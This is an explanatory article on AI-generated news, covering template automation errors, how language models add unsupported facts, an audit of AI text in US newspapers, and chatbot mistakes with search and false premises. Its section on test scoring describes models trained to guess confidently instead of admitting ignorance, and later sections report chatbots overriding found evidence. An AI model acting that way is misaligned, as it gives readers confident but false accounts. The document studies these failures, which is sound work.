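# AI-generated news and analysis: invented facts, authorial voice and trust in journalism

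## How language models came to write news

AI-generated news is news, analysis or opinion that a publisher runs and whose wording comes mostly from a language model, even if a person edits it afterwards. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If a person does most of the writing and uses a model for research, summary, editing or phrasing, the text is called AI-assisted. Ordinary newspapers now publish both kinds. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through a detector, which is software that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. It flagged about 9 percent of them as partly or wholly AI-generated.

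By then, newsrooms had been publishing stories written by software for more than ten years. The older software worked differently, and people could usually find the cause of its errors.

### Templates

Template automation inserts values from a data table into sentences that a person wrote in advance. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, adopted it for company earnings stories in 2014. AP staff had been writing about 300 of these stories a quarter. Poynter (2014) reported that the agency expected to produce up to 4,400 a quarter with software from Automated Insights. By January 2015 it was producing 3,000 a quarter, according to Poynter (2015).

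AP's *Netflix*, a later story of this type, shows that the software can reach each verdict simply by comparing two numbers. The story gives the quarter's profit, then the profit per share, $2.11. It says the results "did not meet Wall Street expectations", because the average forecast of 13 analysts was $2.20. It says revenue "beat Street forecasts", because revenue was $8.83 billion and the forecast was $8.72 billion. A closing line names the software company and the data supplier, Zacks Investment Research.

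Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the project, told White in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that testing had turned up a fair number of errors and that the partners had fixed their causes. After that, practically the only way to get a wrong story was for someone to enter a wrong number. She added that the agency now made far fewer errors than when people wrote the reports. This was AP's account of its own project and included no error counts, but a well-known mistake from 2015 fits it. Netflix had just split its stock seven for one, and AP reported a profit of 6 cents a share against a forecast of 32 cents. Adjusted for the split, the forecast was about 4 cents, so Netflix had beaten it. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* suggested that the software had used estimates from before the split; AP had not yet established the cause. The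 same story said Netflix's share price had fallen 71 percent since the start of the year, an error that Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out, since the price had in fact doubled. A price that doubles and is then divided by seven ends at two-sevenths of where it began, a fall of 71 percent, so the software had calculated correctly from data that left out the split.

The *Los Angeles Times* used a similar program, Quakebot, to report earthquakes. It took details from US Geological Survey (USGS) email alerts and put them into a prewritten template. When a magnitude 4.4 earthquake shook Los Angeles at 6:27 one morning in March 2014, a brief about it appeared three minutes later under the byline of Ken Schwencke, the programmer who had built Quakebot. The *Columbia Journalism Review* noted that he only had to press "publish" (CJR, 2014).

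In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. According to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017), Caltech researchers had accurately corrected the old earthquake's location in a database, but the notification software, which handled dates in Unix time (a running count of seconds), changed 1925 to 2025. The system treated the entry as a new earthquake and emailed its subscribers. CBS News reported that such emails go out before a seismologist has looked at them. Few news organisations acted on this one, according to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, because it was dated eight years in the future, but the *Times* published an article and a tweet. The newspaper told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every post by Quakebot, its earthquake-reporting program, before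 publication, so either the review did not happen that day or the editor missed the year. The *Times* corrected the story the same afternoon, and the US Geological Survey later added a step in which a person confirms an alert.

Template errors can also be obvious to any reader. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* describes an August 2023 soccer story in the *Columbus Dispatch*, owned by the newspaper chain Gannett, that had the field name WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT where the mascot should have been. Jay Allred, co-founder of the supplier Lede AI, blamed bugs in custom code his company had written for Gannett. Readers had also mocked the phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind". Allred told On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that a person had written the phrase, and that people had written and checked every word in the database.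 His interviewer had counted more than 140 articles with that phrase or a similar one on Allred's own local news site that year. A bad line in a template spreads to every story that uses it, but a single deletion was enough to remove this one.

### Predicting the next word

A language model holds no list of sentences from which anyone could delete a bad one. In training, a computer works through a vast quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until, at each point, the model gives a high probability to the word that really came next. To write an article it then goes through the same few steps many hundreds of times:

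1. The request, and any source documents, go in as text.
2. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next.
3. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, and adds it to the text.
4. The calculation runs again on the text as it now stands, until the piece is complete.

If *s* is the source material and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the words of the article, the model calculates p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *s*) in each round, the probability of the next word given the source and the words so far. The source affects that probability, often strongly. But nothing in the procedure forces a word to match an entry in *s*, whereas a blank in a template must be filled from a particular column of data. A phrase may appear because the source supports it or because it commonly follows the words before it, and the two cases look the same on the page.

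Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) compared the two methods in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, using a simple template and several early neural networks to write up basketball games from the same statistics. To keep the networks close to the data, they added a switch that chose, at every word, between copying a value from the table and generating a word freely. An automatic checker then compared the statistics in each text with the table. In the template's summaries 99.3 percent matched, compared with 71.8 percent in those of the best network. The networks scored well ahead of the template on the usual measure of resemblance to human-written summaries. One network's write-up opened with the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, then had the Rockets secure the victory "in front of their home crowd". The table held nothing about a crowd, but sportswriters often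 use that phrase about wins. The template ended every summary with the same two upcoming opponents, the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls, whichever teams had played. The checker did not count this error, but the line that causes it is visible in the code.

Models have improved a great deal since. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models write one or a few sentences from sets of one to nine facts. An AI judge that the researchers had tested against human annotators found unsupported information in only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the two largest models' outputs, compared with 3.6 to 12.8 percent for the smallest models. These were short passages based on tidy data, while a news article contains many passages. If each passage had a 0.7 percent chance of containing unsupported information, and errors were independent, an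 article of twenty passages would have about a 13 percent chance of containing at least one such error. This estimate excludes other mistakes, such as a wrong relation between two correctly named people, which the judge counted separately and found at least as often.

In some of the remaining errors, a model replaced a false value in its data with the true one. Kochelka and colleagues had deliberately altered part of their data, and one record placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013. They told the models to use only the data and to preserve every value, but Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model from Meta, gave the battle's actual year, 1620. Such substitutions were rare, and across all nine models the altered facts lowered the scores only slightly.

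A system can use a language model and keep the traceability of a template. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a model writes rules, typically about five lines of code each, and the rules generate the text. Human annotators found fewer small invented details in this text than in the output of two neural systems, and a person could edit the rules to fix those that remained. The method works for earnings and box scores, but it needs data in a table. Much of what newsrooms now give to models, such as speeches, court judgments and council meetings, doesn't come in that form.

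### Faithful is not the same as true

Researchers call the characteristic error of these systems hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines it narrowly as any stretch of a summary that lacks support in the source document. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source never mentioned. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) illustrates both with a document about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 has an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds a flood has an extrinsic one. Annotators who check text against data make much the same distinction. The guidelines in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) list "incorrect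 fact" and "not checkable" as separate errors, and their example of the latter is a text that calls an actor Indian when the data give no nationality. The word hallucination is also used more widely for fluent but false output where there was no source to compare it with.

Faithfulness means agreement between a text and the source it reports, whether or not the source is right. Quakebot's 2017 story was faithful because it matched the alert, even though it was false. Llama 4 Scout was unfaithful when it added the date 1620, which was correct but not in its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests that true but unsupported additions could make summaries better. That may be so for an encyclopedia, but in a news report such an addition is a statement that no source made and no reporter checked, and readers cannot tell the true additions from the false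 ones.

### Routes into print

Text written by language models reaches readers by several routes, which differ mainly in who sees the text first. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes examples of every route below except the last. Because it lists things that went wrong, it doesn't show how often each route works as intended.

- Staff edit a draft: Cleveland.com has an "Express Desk" byline for stories that AI tools help to produce and that staff, according to the desk's own description, review and edit.
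- A reporter uses a model's summary as research notes, as a *New York Times* reporter did for the views of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre.
- An outside contributor submits the text, as when the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann sent the *Financial Times* a column that he had used AI to condense.
- A supplier syndicates it: King Features sold newspapers a summer reading list, made by a freelancer with AI, that recommended books that do not exist.
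- A site publishes it with little or no editing, as the network Brown Brothers Media did on a large scale, under the names of invented contributors.
- A chatbot answers a reader's question about the news directly, often after retrieval, a step in which the system searches for documents and passes them to the model, and no editor sees the answer before the reader does.

### What a reader is owed

A news report should contain facts that someone has verified, attribute claims to their sources, and put only a speaker's own words inside quotation marks. "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said," wrote Ken Fisher, editor-in-chief of the technology site Ars Technica, in a note that Tobitt reproduces. An analysis should meet the same standards and add a judgement about what the facts mean. The value of that judgement depends on the writer's knowledge of the subject. An opinion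 column argues for a position. Its facts have to be right too, but people read it for a particular person's judgement, and that person answers for it. Paul Gigot, opinion editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, said his test for contributors was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it.

Readers look at the byline to see who is responsible for a story. Schwencke's byline on the 2014 earthquake brief was defensible because he had written the template and set the rules for using it. The meaning of a byline is less clear when nobody composed the sentences, and sometimes the name is wrong. In September 2026, the Ohio reporter Kaitlin Durbin found her byline on a story that Cleveland.com had published during her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site said it had added her name in error, and it changed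 the byline to the Express Desk.

These three failures are easy to confuse. The reading list contained false facts, since it recommended books that did not exist. The *New York Times* article contained a wrong attribution, because the model had put its summary of Poilievre's views in quotation marks and the reporter did not check it against the speech. Even if the summary was fair, it was wrong as a quotation. Attribution also fails when a named person's claim appears in an article as plain fact. Durbin's story misrepresented its author, and would have done so even if every line had been accurate.

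Each failure needs its own check, since an article that passes one may still fail another. In April 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, ran an AI-written column about the gig economy by a contributor using a false identity. The opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, noticed nothing unusual in the text but became suspicious when the invoice arrived in a different name.

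## How much published news is written with AI

The estimate of 9 percent comes from an audit by Russell and colleagues. They began with the web addresses of 6,175 American newspapers and kept the 1,528 whose sites worked and offered an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles. About twice a week from June 15 to September 15, 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, 186,507 in all, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent AI-generated and another 3.9 percent mixed, for a total of 9.1 percent, or 17,059 articles. The count excludes papers that appear only in print and most of those without a feed.

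### What the detector measures

A detector of this kind is a model trained on many texts known to be human or AI-written, from which it learns the patterns of wording that separate the two. Some of these patterns are familiar to readers. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* lists em dashes, words such as "delve", and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". People write these too, so a good detector also relies on subtler patterns in word choice and sentence structure. Pangram splits an article into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines the results into one label.

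"Mixed" should mean that some segments look human and others look AI-written. The label is the same whether a reporter wrote the story and had a model add the background, or a model drafted it and the reporter rewrote half. Russell and colleagues also put two of Pangram's less certain verdicts, "possibly AI" and "likely AI", into this category, so it includes some articles that the detector could not classify confidently.

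A score of 100 percent AI does not show how the writer used AI. Pangram gave that score to a *Washington Post* guest column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth. Schnell told Albergotti (2026, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*) that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. A detector that analyzes wording cannot confirm or refute that account. Pangram may also not detect light editing, because its current version labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier models need only one text*). The 9 percent therefore mostly excludes reporters who use a model for research or a few small corrections.

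AI wording can also reach a story through its sources. When Russell and colleagues tested longer quotations separately, they found 1,376 articles with at least one quotation that looked AI-written. In about seven out of ten of these articles, the reporter's own text looked human. One, in the *Calexico Chronicle*, quoted a polished statement about a school grant that the reporter had probably received already written. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, an article for Pangram, Aerts (2026) reports that 48 percent of the releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text. A reporter who pastes in paragraphs from a release could produce an article that is flagged as AI-written without using a chatbot.

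### Where the flagged articles are

| Group | Detected AI use |
|---|---|
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |

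Most small papers hardly use AI, although the split by circulation can suggest otherwise. Among the 750 smaller papers with a known circulation, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5 percent, but the median was only 2.9 percent, because a minority of heavy users pulls the average up. The difference between small and large papers was not statistically significant in a test that compared them by rank. The circulation figures are rough because they cover about half the articles and mostly describe print sales in 2019. At the extreme of AI use, a site called the *Argonaut* consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters.

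Ownership explains part of the concentration. Pangram flagged more than 15 percent of the articles from two chains of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, compared with under 1 percent at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, the owner of the *Washington Post*. University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* reports rates of 20.9 percent for Boone and 13.4 percent for Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com. The chains use AI for different things. Pangram flagged 81 percent of weather reports at Advance, while at Boone it flagged about two-thirds of science and technology stories and more than half of lifestyle and leisure stories. Weather has the highest rate of any topic, but it makes up less than 1 percent of all articles and only about 2 percent of flagged ones.

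Most of the flagged articles in languages other than English are in Spanish and come from American papers. Machine translation could explain the flags, so Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles into twelve languages and tested them again. The AI scores fell on average, which suggests that translation hides AI writing more often than it makes text look AI-written. They tried only one translation model and no human translators, and they treat the result as exploratory.

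### Opinion pages

The second part of the audit covers 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.56 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for news articles in the same three papers. The gap between opinion and news was widest at the *Post* (5.51 versus 0.55 percent) and narrowest at the *Times* (2.94 versus 1.80 percent). Roughly 86 percent of the flags were for mixed text, in both opinion and news.

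Guest contributors account for most of this AI use, especially politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists stayed below 0.5 percent. In August 2026, Albergotti ran a month of guest pieces from the same papers through Pangram. It rated 10 of the 310 pieces as at least 80 percent AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16 percent in total. Comparing this with the earlier 4.56 percent doesn't show growth, because the earlier figure included staff columnists, who rarely use AI.

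### How often the detector is wrong

In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) describes detection as a classification problem with two kinds of error: flagging a human text and missing an AI one. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI. Russell and colleagues measured it on the 5,029 opinion pieces in their collection from before December 2022. ChatGPT had barely appeared by then, so practically every flag had to be a mistake. Pangram flagged five, a rate of 0.10 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 0.04 to 0.23 percent).

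A rate that low still matters where AI text is rare. Across all three years Pangram flagged 428 opinion pieces, according to Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*. If 0.10 percent of human-written pieces trigger a flag, a collection of 44,803 should produce about 45 false flags, so roughly one flag in ten is probably wrong. At the ends of the confidence interval the number would be 18 or 103. The same error rate gives very different odds in different places:

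| Collection | Flagged | Expected in error at 0.10% | Share of flags in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opinion pieces, 2022–2025 | 428 | about 45 | 10% |
| Opinion pieces, 2025 only | 267 | about 8 | 3% |
| All newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 17,059 | about 187 | 1% |
| News in the three national papers, summer 2025 | about 72 | about 10 | 14% |

The rise in AI-written opinion and the overall figure of 9 percent therefore hold up easily after the correction. A single flag is much weaker evidence for accusing an individual news reporter at a national paper of using AI.

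These calculations apply a rate measured on edited columns in national papers to other writing, where it may not hold. The open version of Pangram that Pew Research Center used flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, which is ten times the rate for the columns. Albergotti mentions Stanford research suggesting that detectors sometimes flag writing by people whose first language isn't English. Schnell, who was born in Venezuela, raised this point about his own case.

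The audit also has a conflict of interest. Two of its authors, Max Spero and Bradley Emi, founded Pangram (CJR, *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, 2026), and the University of Maryland lists two more as working with the company. Pangram profits if people believe that AI text is common and that its product finds it. But anyone can repeat the test on old columns, and other evaluations agree with it. The University of Chicago study that Pangram cites found that the detector wrongly flagged 0.08 percent of human-written news and missed no more than 0.33 percent of AI texts. Desai and colleagues, who also include Emi, found that a newer version flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents. They also used general-purpose models from other companies to classify 1,000 recent news articles, and the leading models' results matched Pangram's on 93 to 98 percent of them.

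A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed less well with Pangram. Russell and colleagues gave it 500 articles Pangram had labelled human and 500 it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. The researchers attribute the gap to how the two products treat mixed text, although the sample left out every article Pangram had labelled mixed. If Pangram was wrong about all 108 disputed articles, about 1.1 percent of all newspaper articles would carry a false AI-generated label. That is more than ten times the error rate on the old columns, so GPTZero probably missed AI writing in most of the 108. Even in that worst case, the overall figure would fall only from 9.1 to about 8 percent.

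### Disclosure and accuracy

Readers of the flagged articles seldom learn that AI was involved. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure by the author in 193 of them. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had policies prohibiting it. In an earlier check of 100 flagged articles, the few disclosures were all on environmental reports such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts.

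They also collected 20,132 stories from across the careers of ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles. The flagged share was practically zero before ChatGPT, 15.7 percent in 2023 and 40.4 percent in 2025, and it reached 90.1 percent for the most prolific of the ten. None of them disclosed any AI use to readers. The researchers selected these reporters as AI users, so the percentages don't describe reporters in general. But the ten reporters' years of unflagged work make it unlikely that Pangram was reacting to their personal styles.

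The researchers manually checked the accuracy of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. In one flagged article about its own history, the *Advocate-Messenger* wrote that it printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week. A *Suncoast News* report on a Board of Commissioners meeting contained quotations that do not match the transcript.

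The difference is too large to be chance, but with samples of 100, the true rates could range from roughly 32 to 51 percent for AI-generated articles and 2 to 11 percent for the others. The check counted any factual inaccuracy as a hallucination, so human-written articles could have them too. It excluded mixed articles, so the 41 percent applies to about 5 percent of published articles, not the 9 percent that includes mixed ones.

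Errors in flagged articles may not have come from the models. Flagged articles come disproportionately from certain small papers and chains, and a newsroom with too few staff to write its own stories may also have too few to check them. Other errors may have been copied from a source's press release. Separating these causes would require comparing articles on the same subjects from the same newsrooms, or tracing each error to the draft where it first appeared.

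### Later counts and other countries

The 9 percent figure covers the summer of 2025. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), the log of the researchers' public dashboard, records that by June 2026 they had added newer articles, expanded the opinion collection to 53,138 pieces and rescored everything with a later version of Pangram, but it gives no new overall percentage.

Outside the United States, measurements are scarce. Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions To Evidence*, trained a detector on Turkish news from 2021 and on ChatGPT's rewrites of the same articles, then applied it to more than 3,500 articles that three large outlets had published from 2023 to 2026. It flagged about 2.5 percent. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, point out that a raw share of flags inherits the detector's errors, and the Turkish result is a good example. If *q*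 is the flagged share, *f* the false positive rate and *s* the share of AI texts that the detector catches, the true share *p* follows from

*q* = *s p* + *f* (1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the American audit, *f* is so small that *p* comes out at about 9.0 percent. Ozdemir's detector misjudged about 3 percent of its test articles in each direction. With *f* at 3 percent and *q* at 2.5, *p* is slightly below zero, so the flags could all be errors. The flagged share also stayed much the same from year to year, which would be odd if journalists had been taking up AI. Surveys suggest that they have been, at least elsewhere. Ozdemir cites a 2025 study in which 56 percent of British journalists used AI professionally at least weekly, and 10 percent used it for first drafts. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) describes exposed cases of AI-written opinion pieces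 in Germany, but these don't show how common the practice is there.

AI text still makes up a much smaller share of what American newspapers publish than of new articles on the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the search-marketing firm Graphite that about half of new English-language articles and listicles have been mainly AI-written since early 2025. The comparable figure for newspapers in summer 2025 is the 5.2 percent of articles labelled AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues, after correcting for detector errors, estimated that 24 percent of all webpages, old and new, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

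These figures are all shares of articles or pages, regardless of readership, and one writer using a model can add many articles. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under the byline of Cris Tolomia on October 8, 2026. Their subjects ranged from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and most of the site's output was rewritten from other sources. Waugh put Tolomia's output at around 20,000 words a day. In an eight-hour day, 52 articles would leave about nine minutes for each. The average newspaper in the American audit contributed 122 articles over three months, which one writer at this pace would exceed on the third day.

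## How models add facts that their sources do not contain

The audit of American newspapers did not trace how errors got into the articles it labelled AI-generated. A model can supply a false fact from its training, take one from a document in its search results, or build on a mistake in the user's request. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, a good archive does not help a reporter who asks about the wrong person.

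### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces one group of errors to the statistics of training. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Models rarely misspell common words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model can reproduce only those in its training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, but an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

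The argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once.
2. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates how much is missing. About 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same kinds of text would concern people whose birthday the training text never gave.
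3. Text about someone's birthday usually gives the date, so a model that imitates the text well also gives a date, and seldom writes "I don't know".
4. For the people missing from its training, that date is a guess with 364 ways to be wrong. The model therefore gets about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

Let *s* be the share of facts seen once, *m* the number of possible wrong answers, *N* the number of training examples, and *δ* a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the text. Then, with at least 99 percent probability,

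error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

For *s* = 20 percent, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and *δ* = 0, the error rate is at least 18 percent.

A more general result in the same paper relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in the easier task of judging whether a finished statement is valid. If half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model misjudges close to half of them, so nearly everything it writes on the subject can be wrong.

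News is full of facts that appear rarely or never in a model's training text. A local paper may be the only place that printed how a councillor voted or how old a crash victim was, and yesterday's events are too recent for any model's training text to include.

Kalai and colleagues point out that not every model must invent facts, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026) notes that the first version of their framework counts any statement in the training documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version assumes that the training text has no errors, so models trained on real text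 can be expected to do worse than the formula suggests.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce such errors, and compare them on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero. Even a date picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Training a model to get the highest score therefore tends to produce one that guesses.

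A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing score worse than abstaining, which always scores zero. If a mistake loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty must be *t*/(1 − *t*). The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3. The table shows the expected score of answering.

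| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (threshold 50%) | 3 points (threshold 75%) | 9 points (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model with a 60 percent chance of being right should answer if a wrong answer loses one point and abstain if it loses three. Kalai and colleagues want the major tests to state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions. They expect little from separate tests for hallucination, because most tests that developers compete on would still reward guessing.

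The argument identifies an incentive but does not measure how many false statements result from it. Chatbots now refuse fewer questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC, counted 17 refusals to 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots failed to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. NewsGuard links this change to the arrival of web search, so the way developers grade their models may not be the main reason for it.

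### When the search returns the wrong document

Retrieval should reduce guessing, because the model can take its facts from documents. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a feature about an author, and the accompanying fact box got his prizes and books wrong. Politiken had a tool for making fact boxes from its own archive, but editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler, quoted by Tobitt, said someone had searched in an open AI tool instead and nobody had checked the result. An author's lesser prizes may appear in very few places, so a general tool would probably fill the gaps with guesses. Politiken's published correction was less clear about the cause. It mentioned tests of tools based on the archive and a human check that was not done properly, but not the open tool.

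Tools that draw on a news archive can also invent facts. The American outlet Politico offered subscribers a tool that builds reports from its journalists' work. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports a complaint from its staff union that the tool had described lobbying by a guild of basket weavers that does not exist. The newspaper chain McClatchy tells its journalists that its rewriting tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", an assurance that CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) quotes with some scepticism. Language models generate text in a way that makes such a guarantee impossible.

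Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a study led from Stanford University, measured how often retrieval is at fault. They put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reports to six chatbots that could search the web. Three AI judges then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
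| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or periods | 1.8% |
| The model lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

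Failed searches and mismatched sources together account for 71.5 percent. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. English-language maritime sources put the share at 10 to 12 percent, and a model that found those sources used their figure. Such an answer matches a source and may be defensible, but it is not what the BBC reported. All six chatbots did worst on the Hindi questions, averaging 79 percent correct, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other services. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a reader in India would get.

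The 71.5 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors. A chatbot also writes its own search queries and chooses among the results, so some of these failures come from the model as much as from the search engine. Still, much of the accuracy depends on search. When Suzgun and colleagues turned it off for the American and Canadian questions, scores fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

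In a few cases a chatbot lost a point for a fact that was true. A BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, and the scoring used that figure. The usual figure is 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles), which matched a different answer option and was marked wrong.

Old documents can also lead models to present outdated information as current. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope, though the same answer gave the date of his death in April. Copilot also said, in response to a question about bird flu, that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The EBU traced this claim to a 2006 BBC article. A search that finds nothing can also lead to a false statement. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

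### False premises

A user may also put the false fact into the question. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in questions about American and Canadian news and gave 100 of these questions to each of four chatbots. One question asked what share of the Project 2025 policies the White House had begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The figure in the source article, 53 percent, came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Another question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, when the article had described the nine victims. The sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer", was correct in both examples.

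| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These chatbots scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions from the same days. On the questions that contained a mistake, GPT-5 did hardly better than the roughly 17 percent expected from choosing at random. Claude's reasoning often pointed out the mistake, but it still picked a wrong option. With 100 questions each, the scores could be off by eight to ten points. Suzgun and colleagues regard the test as a probe of the chatbots' limits, since real users may make other kinds of mistakes.

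Chatbots did much better in August 2026 on false premises taken from propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and repeated fewer of them uncritically than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had shelled in June. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

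Newer models may explain part of the difference. The availability of corrections may also contribute, because propaganda circulates widely and attracts published rebuttals that a search can find, while a detail that one reporter misremembered usually has no published rebuttal.

Chatbots sometimes reject a true premise. In June 2025 the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films. After their spacecraft malfunctioned, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days.

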